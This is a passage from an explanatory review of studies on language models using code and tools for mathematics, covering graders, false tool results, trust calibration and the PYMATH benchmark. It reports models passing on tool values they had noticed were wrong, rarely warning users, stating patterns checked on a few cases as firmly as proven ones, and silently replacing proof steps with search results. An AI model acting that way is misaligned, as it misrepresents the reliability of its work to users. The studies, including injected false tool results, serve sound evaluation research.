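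The problem and its proof come from *Hyperbolic knots with arbitrarily large torsion order in knot Floer homology* (Himeno and Teragaito, 2024). Himeno and Teragaito derive the Alexander polynomial for all p ≥ 2 and k ≥ 1, which gives them all the gaps. From the gaps they calculate a function whose slope near 0 is the first torsion order and whose value at 1 is the second. Their paper had been public for a year and a half when the study appeared, so the agent may also have had some memory of the result.

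The second formula does not hold for all the knots. It gives 0 for p = 2 and p = 3, but Himeno and Teragaito note that the second torsion order is 0 only for an unknotted loop. The question asked about p ≥ 4, so the agent did not have to discover this exception. A pattern can also fail later, as one in Padhi's project did at the sixth value after holding for five in a row. Claude had reported patterns confirmed on five values as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically. For k = 1, the agent's second formula also rested on five values.

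On another problem, which involved counting certain permutations, GPT-5.5 checked its pattern a little more thoroughly. It first listed the permutations directly for small cases and got counts of 1, 2, 6, 14, 35 and 89. It then wrote a program that used a different counting method to produce a longer sequence, and compared that sequence with a formula. A second method makes a coding error easier to notice, but the formula is still an extrapolation beyond the cases computed.

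### Right answers from poorly grounded code

*Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) examined the programs behind models' final answers. It tested five older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, on the harder school problems in the ASDiv set. Three of the models also attempted MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

They call a program grounded if it applies a relevant mathematical rule, whether by calling a library function, implementing the function itself, or, on simple problems, using plain arithmetic. Ungrounded programs search through all possible values without mathematical guidance, combine incoherent steps, or just return a result. They labelled 300 programs by hand and used 210 of them to train a small classifier, which sorts programs by features such as the number of loops, function calls and unused variables.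 On the other 90, the classifier matched the human labels 81% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which they tried as a judge, matched them 73% of the time.

On the school problems, the share of ungrounded programs ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5 to 43% for Llama 3.1, with GPT-4 at 26%. Many ungrounded programs gave the right answer. Combining these shares with the accuracy for each kind of program suggests that about a fifth of GPT-4's right answers and roughly half of Llama's came from ungrounded code. These figures are rough, given the classifier's error rate. On the competition problems, the number of library-based programs halved, and brute-force searches and bare results doubled.

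Ungrounded programs were sometimes more accurate than grounded ones. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 was right 62.5% of the time when its program only returned a result and 48.6% of the time when it called a mathematical library. A model may well leave out the computation mainly on problems that are easy or that it remembers from training, so these figures don't show that leaving it out helps. Al-Khalili and colleagues suspect memorisation.

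Brute force can also be sound. If a problem has only a thousand possible answers, a search through all of them settles the question, but a search through the first thousand of infinitely many may not. A classifier based on code structure cannot distinguish these cases, so "ungrounded" covers some sound programs.

A grounded program can still be wrong. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined why Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 did badly even with library functions, and found that 18 of 20 such programs used the wrong mathematical concept. Some of Llama's programs computed the greatest common divisor when the problem needed the least common multiple, or the reverse.

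In 8 of another 20 programs, the model had worked out a step itself and written only the resulting number into the code. In an example from the annotation guidelines, one number is twice another, their sum is 12, and the task is to find their greatest common divisor. The program sets the numbers to 4 and 8 and has Python compute only the divisor. These values are correct, but if the model had got them wrong, the program would still have run without an error, and a reader might have believed that Python had calculated everything.

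### When the grader refuses a right answer

The solve rates in the SageMath study also depend on the program that compares each answer with the reference. It subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. This symbolic check accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the other 60.8% by majority vote and overturned 30.8% of the rejections, or 747 answers. Snopov and Magai also inspected 30% of the cases at this stage by hand and treated the human verdict as final.

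A symbolic check can reject a right answer because no simplification procedure recognises every pair of equal expressions, or because the code omits an assumption from the problem. For example, √(x²) equals x when x is positive, but SymPy does not reduce their difference to zero unless the program has declared x positive.

Decimal precision causes a similar problem. The reference answer to the differential-equation problem has 30 decimal places, and GPT-5.5's calculation produced more. The two values differ by about 7 × 10⁻³³, so a strict comparison would reject GPT-5.5's more precise value.

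Such false rejections are the most common error of rule-based checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the programs that grade language models' answers during training. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Even a tiny difference in notation can cause a rejection. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which a checker rejects an answer because it contains ∞ where the reference has +∞.

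Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the standard configuration of one widely used library, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

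Making a checker more tolerant can lead to false passes. One of the four checkers, which uses SymPy, also accepts numbers that differ by no more than one part in 10,000. Xin found that it therefore accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. A wrong loop bound produces this kind of error in counting problems.

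Unclear instructions about the form of an answer can have the same effect as a strict checker. In a first version of the Eurostat experiment, the grader required a particular label in ranked lists and a particular format for units, but neither was in the prompt. This lowered the measured accuracy with error messages by 23.4 points, and Necula repeated the experiment with complete instructions.

In the SageMath study, about a third of the answers counted as correct were counted on the judges' verdicts, with the share ranging from 23% to 44% depending on the model. Snopov and Magai therefore warn against reading much into small differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, for instance, are only two problems apart. The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of verdicts, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi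 cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. All three judges in the SageMath study were also among the models being graded.

The grading chain re-examines rejected answers but not accepted ones. Snopov and Magai report that the symbolic check alone made the right decision in 81.3% of cases, but they compare it with the final verdict, which never overturns an acceptance. The figure can therefore reflect false rejections, but it counts any false passes as correct decisions.

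## False tool results that agents believe and correct results that they ignore

An agent can reach a wrong answer by accepting a false value that a program returns or by rejecting a correct one. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other because one found that agents often accept false values and the other found that they often reject correct ones.

### One false result in an easy problem

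*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) placed a hidden program between the agent and its mathematical tools. In half of the trials, the program was set to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. It changed at most one result per trial, so a repeated call returned the true value. The 31 problems covered arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory, and the agents ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. The basic idea goes back to *Tools Fail* (2024), which gave language models simple sums together with the output of a broken calculator.

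In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The answer is 4/3 × (27 − 1) = 104/3, or about 34.7, but Haiku received 156/5, or 31.2, and reported that. A rough estimate would not have exposed the error, because the curve rises from 4 to 36 over an interval of length 2 and any value between 8 and 72 looks possible.

With working tools and no checking, both models got every graded problem right. With one false tool result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi then tried three remedies. Under mandatory reflection, the agent submits an answer, is told to check its reasoning and tool use, and must submit again. The other two remedies are optional. The agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, or it may call a tool that tests the result by a different operation, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

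| Policy | Haiku 4.5, right answers | Sonnet 5, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Mandatory reflection | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Optional test by another operation | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

The whole advantage of mandatory reflection over no checking comes from only eight problems for Haiku and five for Sonnet, and five is too few to rule out chance by the usual standard (p = 0.0625). Twelve of Haiku's 20 errors come from the four modular arithmetic problems, which it got wrong under every policy except mandatory reflection.

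One modular problem is to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The sum is 7,240, which is 19 × 381 + 1, so the remainder is 1, but the tool returned 0. With the fresh reviewer available, Sonnet calculated 7,240 correctly but wrote that the remainder was 0 and submitted that answer without calling the reviewer. The agents' instructions to use the tools "rather than doing arithmetic or algebra by hand" may have encouraged this.

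### How often agents check, and how often checking works

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi split the success rate into two parts. If S means that the final answer is right and C means that the agent checked the result, then

Pr(S) = Pr(C) × Pr(S given C) + Pr(not C) × Pr(S given not C).

A check is any visible attempt to confirm the result, such as repeating the computation, solving the problem another way, or calling a verifier. For the two models together, the counts are:

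| Policy | Trials with a check | Right after a check | Right without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reflection | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional test by another operation | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

For the fresh reviewer, the formula gives 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353, or about 80%. Checking nearly always worked, so the policies differ mainly in how often the agents checked. If the agents with an optional reviewer had checked as often as those under mandatory reflection, and the extra checks had worked just as well, their success rate would have been about 94%.

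That second assumption is doubtful. Agents may check mainly when a result looks odd, which is also when the error is easiest to find. The study's way of identifying checks also raises the success rate, because an agent that has noticed a discrepancy will usually leave a trace that counts as a check. In one trial, for example, Haiku redid the integral by hand and wrote that it got 104/3 but the tool had returned 156/5. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi therefore claim only a correlation between checking and success.

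The experiment provides even less evidence about the optional verifiers themselves. Agents called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and the other verifier in 19 of 55, so most of the checks were the agents' own. Overall accuracy was 80% with the fresh reviewer available, 82% with the other verifier available, and 77% with no verifier. A fair comparison would require agents to use each verifier.

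The 100% success rate under mandatory reflection depends partly on the fault being temporary. In 11 of the 55 trials, the agent repeated the call that had returned the false result and got the true value. If all 11 would have failed with a permanently broken tool, the success rate would be 44 of 55, or 80%, which is no better than with an optional verifier. That assumption is pessimistic, because some agents had found the error before they repeated the call. When the tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, Sonnet worked out 16 by hand and flagged the result as wrong before running the calculation again. But a permanent fault could also have affected some of the 39 trials in which the agent made a different call, since those calls also returned true values.

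### Faults that stay and numbers that are hard to check

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested a persistent fault. Each of their 300 problems required one operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The agent wrote Python code, and the system multiplied every number in the output by a factor that was fixed for each problem, so rerunning the program produced the same kind of error.

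The version with smaller errors changed a result by at most a factor of two and reversed the sign in half of the problems. In this version, 14 models submitted a false value in 35.5% of runs on average. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems that the models could solve without a tool. It ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. These models are smaller or cheaper than the best of 2026, but most of them did not need the tool. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93% of the problems unaided but submitted the false value on about half of those.

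Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs that ended with a false value. The smaller model had mentioned the correct value in 73% of these runs and the larger one in 64%. The models had noticed a conflict in even more of these runs, so noticing a problem was not enough to prevent the error. Across the tests with code and with web search, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value included a warning to the user about it.

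Another weakness of *When Tools Lie* is that its problems can be solved in one's head. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested agents on both school arithmetic and chemistry questions, using a calculator with a 15% chance of returning a false result on each call. In arithmetic, five models used the false result in 184 of the 1,702 cases where the records allowed a judgment (10.8%). In chemistry, where the numbers were energies such as −46.2465, they used it in 164 of 260 cases (63.1%). Three of the five often repeated a faulty calculation in arithmetic, but none did so in chemistry.

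The size of this difference is uncertain because the errors also differed between arithmetic and chemistry. Most false results in arithmetic were off by one or two or had two digits swapped, while those in chemistry were off by 5%. Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of the effect, but that still makes a 100% recovery rate unlikely on problems where an agent needs the tool. Sonnet 5 was tested only on arithmetic, where it used 42 of 385 false results (11%).

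The arithmetic test also shows why checks are hard to count. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the false value in 260 of 460 cases without repeating the calculation or commenting on it. The model may have done some of this checking in reasoning that Anthropic's interface does not return. Similar silent corrections could explain how agents in *When Tools Lie* sometimes got the right answer without a visible check.

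Telling agents to check each result made no difference in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested the instruction on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with tasks such as managing files and booking travel. The agents treated a plausible false value as a problem in about 60% of trials with or without the instruction. Across all six models in the study, the rate was 58.8% for false values and 91.3% for explicit error messages. Agents also reacted as if there were a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections were probably unrelated to the fault.

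Mandatory reflection may work better because it arrives as a separate message and the agent cannot finish without responding to it. This is still a guess, because the tasks were so different. Instructions can also help. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of runs that ended with a false value fell from 40.2% to 30.4%.

### A correct 17 and a wrong 18

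The second study found the opposite error. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined open models trained with reinforcement learning to combine written reasoning with Python. The models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family and have 4 to 32 billion parameters. A language model judged more than 32,000 attempts at mathematical problems.

In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the judge found a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the output of its code. In more than half of these cases, the model followed its reasoning. The judge also found wrong answers in which the code had returned the correct result, a failure that Xu and colleagues call "Tool Ignored". These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four benchmarks.

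In one example, the problem is to find a², where a is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is x² + y². Since x² = 2y + 18, this equals y² + 2y + 18, or (y + 1)² + 17. Its minimum is therefore 17, at y = −1, where x is 4 or −4. The model's code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its reasoning and gave that as its answer.

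The wrong answer, 18, is somewhat plausible because it is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis. But one substitution would have refuted it, since the point (4, −1) lies on the curve and its squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17. The model had a correct result from the tool and could easily have confirmed it.

The 15% is a share of the errors, so for a model that solves 80% of the problems it would amount to 3% of all answers. The judge had to determine only whether the code's output was correct, not why the final answer differed from it, so a copying mistake would count as ignoring the tool. So would a right answer that the grader rejected because of its format. Xu and colleagues do not report how often human readers agreed with the judge.

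*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) provides some more direct evidence that correct results go unused. Models had to predict the output of computer programs. When a model made a calculation error, the researchers gave it the verified result and asked it to continue from there. About 40% of these errors remained. In some cases the model failed to work the result into its reasoning, and in others it made a new mistake afterwards.

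### A threshold for trusting code

To help a model decide when to believe its code, Xu and colleagues propose Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration. It requires no further training. The method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens while it writes a program. For a program of n tokens, let pᵢ be the probability of the likeliest token at position i. The confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

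C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If C is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the model has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. If C is lower, the sentence says that the model has no confidence in the code and should consider improving it or changing its approach.

Suppose a program has 50 tokens, 49 with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.2. The score is 0.959, so the model is told to reconsider. If the program has 100 tokens, 99 at 0.99 and one at 0.2, the score is 0.974 and the model is told to trust the result. A single low-probability token therefore lowers the score less in a longer program, even if it is in the decisive line.

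All eight models improved with this method, by an average of 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across five benchmarks. The average weights each benchmark equally, although two are very small. The largest gain, for the 32-billion-parameter model ReTool, comes mainly from about four more correct answers out of 30 on one competition set and five out of 40 on another. The four 7-billion-parameter models gained 10 to 17 points on the Minerva benchmark but only 1 to 3 on MATH-500, a difference Xu and colleagues do not explain. On a newer competition set, three of the models gained 4 to 7 points, which is one or two problems out of 30.

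Accuracy was stable for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. It dropped when the threshold was so low that the model always got the instruction to trust its code, or so high that it never got it. These models' code is wrong often enough that always accepting its output would reduce accuracy.

The score rates the code and takes no account of the output. In the integral problem from *When Tools Lie*, the call to the tool was simple and correct, so it would probably get a high score. The system would then tell the agent to believe 156/5. A program that solves a misread problem could also score highly if the model wrote it without hesitation. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), which introduced one of the eight models, warns that code with faulty logic can return valid-looking output and end the model's reasoning too early. An instruction to trust the result could make this worse.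 (Whether a model's stated confidence is any more reliable is a separate matter, since this score comes from token probabilities.)

### Why one study finds too much trust and the other too little

The studies look at different conflicts. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi supplied false results on problems that both models could solve with working tools, so an agent would go wrong mainly by trusting the tool too much. Their trials with working tools could have shown too little trust, but under mandatory reflection each model questioned a correct result in only 1 of 31 trials, and neither gave a wrong answer because of it.

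Xu and colleagues started from wrong answers that models gave with a working interpreter. A model that accepts a correct output usually answers correctly, which keeps it out of this sample. The sample therefore contains many rejections of correct results, however rare they are overall. In just under half of the conflicts, the model made the opposite mistake and followed its code to a wrong answer, presumably because the code was wrong.

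To judge whether a model trusts a tool too much or too little, we need to know which was right when they disagreed. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) tested this on factual questions by first asking each model for its own answer and then giving it a tool result known to be right or wrong. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trusted the tool too much far more often than too little. They kept a correct answer against a false result in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases.

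Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the lowest figure, 6.5%. Four of the models that Xu and colleagues tested are also based on Qwen2.5-7B, so neither size nor model family can explain the difference on its own. Their additional training, which rewarded them for solving mathematical problems through long reasoning, may have contributed. But factual questions also differ from mathematics, because a model usually cannot rederive a date the way it can a number.

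The instructions also differed. The Claude models in *When Tools Lie* were told to use tools instead of calculating by hand, so they had no result of their own to compare with the tool's. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the models in the other study, describes the code's output as only auxiliary and lets the model choose whether to believe it. The models in that study also tend to reason at length before writing code, so they often already have an answer when the output arrives.

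How much a model should trust a result also depends on where it comes from. When a model writes its own program and the output contradicts its reasoning, either may be wrong, so some distrust is sensible. A calculator that performs a fixed operation gives much less reason for doubt. Whether a model accepts a result also depends on how it receives it. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false program output in 40.2% of runs when it came through a tool call, but in only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two set-ups differed in other respects, such as whether the model could run code at all, but the gap is too large to treat trust as a fixed property of a model.

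So the findings are compatible, and an agent can make both errors. No experiment has yet done for mathematics what *MemToC* did for facts, by giving the same models both correct and false results on problems they can and cannot solve alone. Without one, it is difficult to tell whether a remedy improves an agent's judgment or only changes how much it trusts its tools. Varlamov and colleagues saw such a change in trust when they fine-tuned a Mistral model on examples of both correct and false results. The model kept a correct answer against a false result in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but when its own answer was wrong, it followed a correct tool in only 57.9% of cases, down from 86.0%.

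### What tool use itself costs

Even a working tool can lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They gave three models school word problems, most of them with added sentences that were irrelevant to the solution, and introduced the parts of a tool-using agent one at a time:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
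|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the new format lowered the score by 4.0 percentage points and the useless tool lowered it by another 37.9, while a working calculator raised it by 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points. The model also did worse with the calculator on the original problems, scoring 75.4% compared with 93.2% in prose, so the irrelevant sentences were not the main cause.

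Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in the third row to the tool-calling procedure. That probably overstates the procedure's effect, because part of the drop comes from the agent not getting the useful result that a working tool would return. The overall difference between prose and a working calculator is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the set-up. The system forced the agent to begin with a tool call, and Qwen3-32B made only about one call per problem, although the problems usually take several steps. The most common failure was making too few successful calculations to reach the answer.

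The calculator also helped little on these problems. It corrected hundreds of answers that were wrong with the useless tool, but the models could solve 90% to 95% of those problems in prose. This helps explain why SageMath raised every model's score on research problems, while a calculator lowered all three scores here. A tool's benefits are most likely to outweigh its harms when the model cannot do the calculation alone, but that is also when the model is least able to detect a false result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading results can make an agent perform worse than it would with no feedback.

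Some of the losses fit the failure that Xu and colleagues describe. In 93 of GPT-4.1-mini's 585 wrong answers, or 16%, the calculator's last output was the correct final answer, but the model gave a different one. The same happened in 1% and 3% of the two Qwen models' wrong answers. In another test, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model asked it to compute, and GPT-4.1-mini still got 17.8% of the problems wrong.

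That last figure is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it appears. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total, which is 72. If the model uses the calculator to find half of 48 and receives 72, it has good reason to doubt the result. If it accepts 72 as the number for May and adds 48, it gets 120, so the model can fail by trusting the correct final answer when the calculator returns it for an intermediate step.

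Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy from using a calculator. They used a small classifier that decides, when the agent tries to stop, whether it must take another step with the tool. On a held-out set of problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. A prompt to reflect after each calculation brought it to 74.9%, still about 8 points below the model's accuracy in prose without the calculator.

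## PYMATH: right answers whose justification is missing

An agent can call a tool correctly, get a correct result and report the right answer without adequately justifying it. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this "tool-induced myopia": a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. It may list cases instead of proving a general claim, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. Using code for a calculation inside a complete derivation, such as evaluating a determinant, does not count as tool-induced myopia.

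### A minimum found by searching

Their main example asks for the smallest value of

S = a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4),

where a, b, c and d are at least 0 and add up to 4. It is Problem 6 in Art of Problem Solving's *2017 USAMO Problems*, a copy of the paper from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to prove their answers.

With the interpreter, the model began with simple cases. If one variable is 4 and the rest are 0, S is 1, and if all four are 1, S is 0.8. A numerical check then gave 2/3 at a = 2. In a second call, the model tried other patterns and random points and found no smaller value, so it concluded that the minimum is 2/3.

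That is correct, but the solution proves only that the minimum is at most 2/3, since S is 2/12 + 2/4 = 2/3 at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. It does not rule out a lower value, because the search tried finitely many of infinitely many points. The problem has three free variables, so a dip 1% as wide as the region in every direction would fill about a millionth of it, and a million random points would miss the dip 37% of the time. This expression has no such dip, but the model did not show that.

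Random Math, a problem wiki, has a short proof. The average of three non-negative numbers is never less than the cube root of their product, so b³ + 4 = b³/2 + b³/2 + 4 ≥ 3b². It follows that

4a/(b³ + 4) = a − ab³/(b³ + 4) ≥ a − ab/3.

The same holds for the other three terms, and adding all four gives

4S ≥ 4 − (ab + bc + cd + da)/3.

The expression in brackets equals (a + c)(b + d). These two factors add to 4, so their product is at most 4. Therefore 4S ≥ 8/3, and S ≥ 2/3 at every allowed point, including points not tried in any search.

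Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast the search with the same model's solution without tools, which they present as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. In the shortened form they print, that solution is closer to a proof than the search is, but it is also incomplete. It compares the boundary of the region with "the only symmetric critical point", a = b = c = d = 1, without ruling out a lower value at an asymmetric point inside.

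### The benchmark and its four measures

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark called PYMATH. They started with 3,472 competition problems and had GPT-5 judge whether Python would help with each and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems where GPT-5 judged that Python would help but not be enough, and set aside 1,000 of these for evaluation.

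Seven models solved the problems with and without their provider's code interpreter. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025. The models decided when to run code.

The first measure is the share of right final answers. The other three apply only to solutions whose answer is right. For the win rate, GPT-5 compares the solution a model wrote with tools to the one it wrote without them. It scores both for logical errors, unproven assumptions, unsuitable strategies, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, and the solution with the lower average score wins. These four error types come from *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which used them to classify faults in models' olympiad proofs.

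GPT-5 measures the miss rate by splitting a reference solution into steps and counting those that the model's solution lacks. If the reference has ten steps and the model's solution contains six of them, the miss rate is 40%. The step score comes from a small Qwen model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to recognise wrong ones.

### What changed with the interpreter

In this table, the arrows lead from the version without tools to the version with them:

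| Model | Right answers (%) | Comparisons won with tools (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
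| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |

Averaged over the seven rows, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with tools, but the versions with tools won only 47.6% of the comparisons. Their share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and their step score fell from 76.7 to 71.1. The paper's abstract gives a stronger figure, saying that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This refers to GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of the comparisons without tools and 41.4% with them, a difference of 17.2 percentage points.

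Claude Opus 4 is a clear exception, since its solutions with tools won 58.6% of the comparisons. The result for o4-mini was practically a tie. These two models also gained by far the most accuracy. The other five mostly lost the comparisons and gained only 1.3 points of accuracy on average, so the averages across all seven models combine two different patterns. GPT-5 is the clearest example of better answers with worse arguments.

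The error types help explain the result for Opus 4. On problems that both versions solved, the version with tools made algebra and arithmetic mistakes 10.3 points less often and used unsuitable strategies 9.0 points less often, but it made unproven assumptions 5.8 points more often. Because the win rate averages all four error types, a solution can win through better arithmetic even if its argument is less well justified.

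Logic errors rose for all seven models, by 3.1 points on average, and unproven assumptions rose by an average of 3.4 points. Algebra and arithmetic errors fell by 2.4 points on average, but fell for only four models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that unsuitable strategies became more common "in almost all cases", but their figures do not support this, since these errors increased for four models and decreased for three.

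For most models, solutions with more tool calls also lost more comparisons with the other version, lacked more reference steps and had lower step scores. The length and complexity of the code were not significantly related to the share of missing steps. Harder problems probably lead to more calls and have longer reference solutions, so the calls may not have caused the omissions. The comparisons are better evidence of whether they did, because each pairs two solutions to the same problem.

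### How strong the evidence is

GPT-5 selected the problems, graded the answers, compared the solutions, listed the missing steps and classified the errors. Two of the researchers checked its selection on a sample of 40 problems. They both agreed with 76.2% of its decisions to include a problem, apparently 16 out of 21, so perhaps a quarter of PYMATH does not fit the definition. The researchers report no similar check of the comparisons.

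Earlier in 2025, language models were often poor judges of proofs. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found that a single judge of the whole solution agreed poorly with human graders, but separate judges for each kind of flaw agreed well. Judges have since improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that its automated grading gave almost all proofs the same score as human graders did, though that does not validate GPT-5's verdicts on PYMATH.

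The largest loss in the table is also hard to attribute to tool results, because GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If the same share applies to the problems it solved, and the two versions were equally good whenever neither used code, the version with tools would have won 41.8% of comparisons even if it had lost every one in which it ran code. It actually won slightly fewer, 41.4%, so under these assumptions something else must have contributed, such as a difference in the set-up, chance, or an effect of having the tool available without using it. Opus 4 provides further evidence against attributing the loss to tool results, since it ran code on 99.8% of the problems and won most of its comparisons.

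Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved about 250 problems in each version, and a win rate of 45.6% on that many comparisons is compatible with an even split. GPT-5's 44.0% comes from several hundred comparisons and is much harder to explain by chance.

The miss rate has a different weakness, because a problem can have more than one valid solution. The proof of the minimum above uses an inequality between averages, and a complete solution by calculus would share almost none of its steps. This may be why even the solutions without tools lack nearly half of the reference steps. With tools, the miss rate rises by an average of 2.6 points, about a quarter of a step in a ten-step solution. The increase occurred in all seven models, so it is probably not just noise, but it could arise if models with tools more often take a valid route that differs from the reference.

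The step scores are even less reliable. They rank GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that scoring models of this kind handle long chains of reasoning poorly.

They also read some of the solutions themselves. For each model, they chose the ten with the highest miss rates among solutions that had a right answer, had lost the comparison, and contained a step flagged as wrong. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Because they chose the most suspicious cases, this figure doesn't measure how common the failure is overall. All the measures pointed to myopia in these cases, but human readers did not find it in almost half of them.

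In the solutions examined, weaker models often marked the switch from argument to search with a phrase such as "one numerically finds". GPT-5 used code results in place of steps in the argument without comment, so a reader has to notice that a step is missing.

The PYMATH study did not examine solutions without tools in the same way. Models also replace arguments with examples when they have no interpreter. Sheng and colleagues gave 29 models olympiad inequalities and asked for rigorous steps. On average, 59.7% of a model's solutions generalised improperly from special cases and 85.0% had a logical gap. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and sound reasoning throughout. Access to code may therefore worsen an existing tendency, and the PYMATH results are consistent with a modest increase in it.

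Newer models write better proofs. By May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported strong results on difficult proof competitions, but models still frequently "proved" false statements. In *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, the most common fault was a missing central argument, which accounted for 41.2% of the proofs that did not earn full credit.

It is also unclear whether the models in the PYMATH study reasoned less or only wrote down less of their reasoning. The measures apply to the written solution, and models such as GPT-5 do part of their reasoning out of the user's sight. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that tool calls can shorten a model's reasoning on mathematical tasks without necessarily improving the answer, which fits either explanation. Not every model uses code as a substitute for reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking working out a solution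 itself and then using Python to confirm it. But whether a model skipped a step or only left it out of the written solution, the step is missing for a user who needs to check the argument.

### A sentence of advice and a round of training

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence after each problem, as if the model had written it. The sentence tells the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

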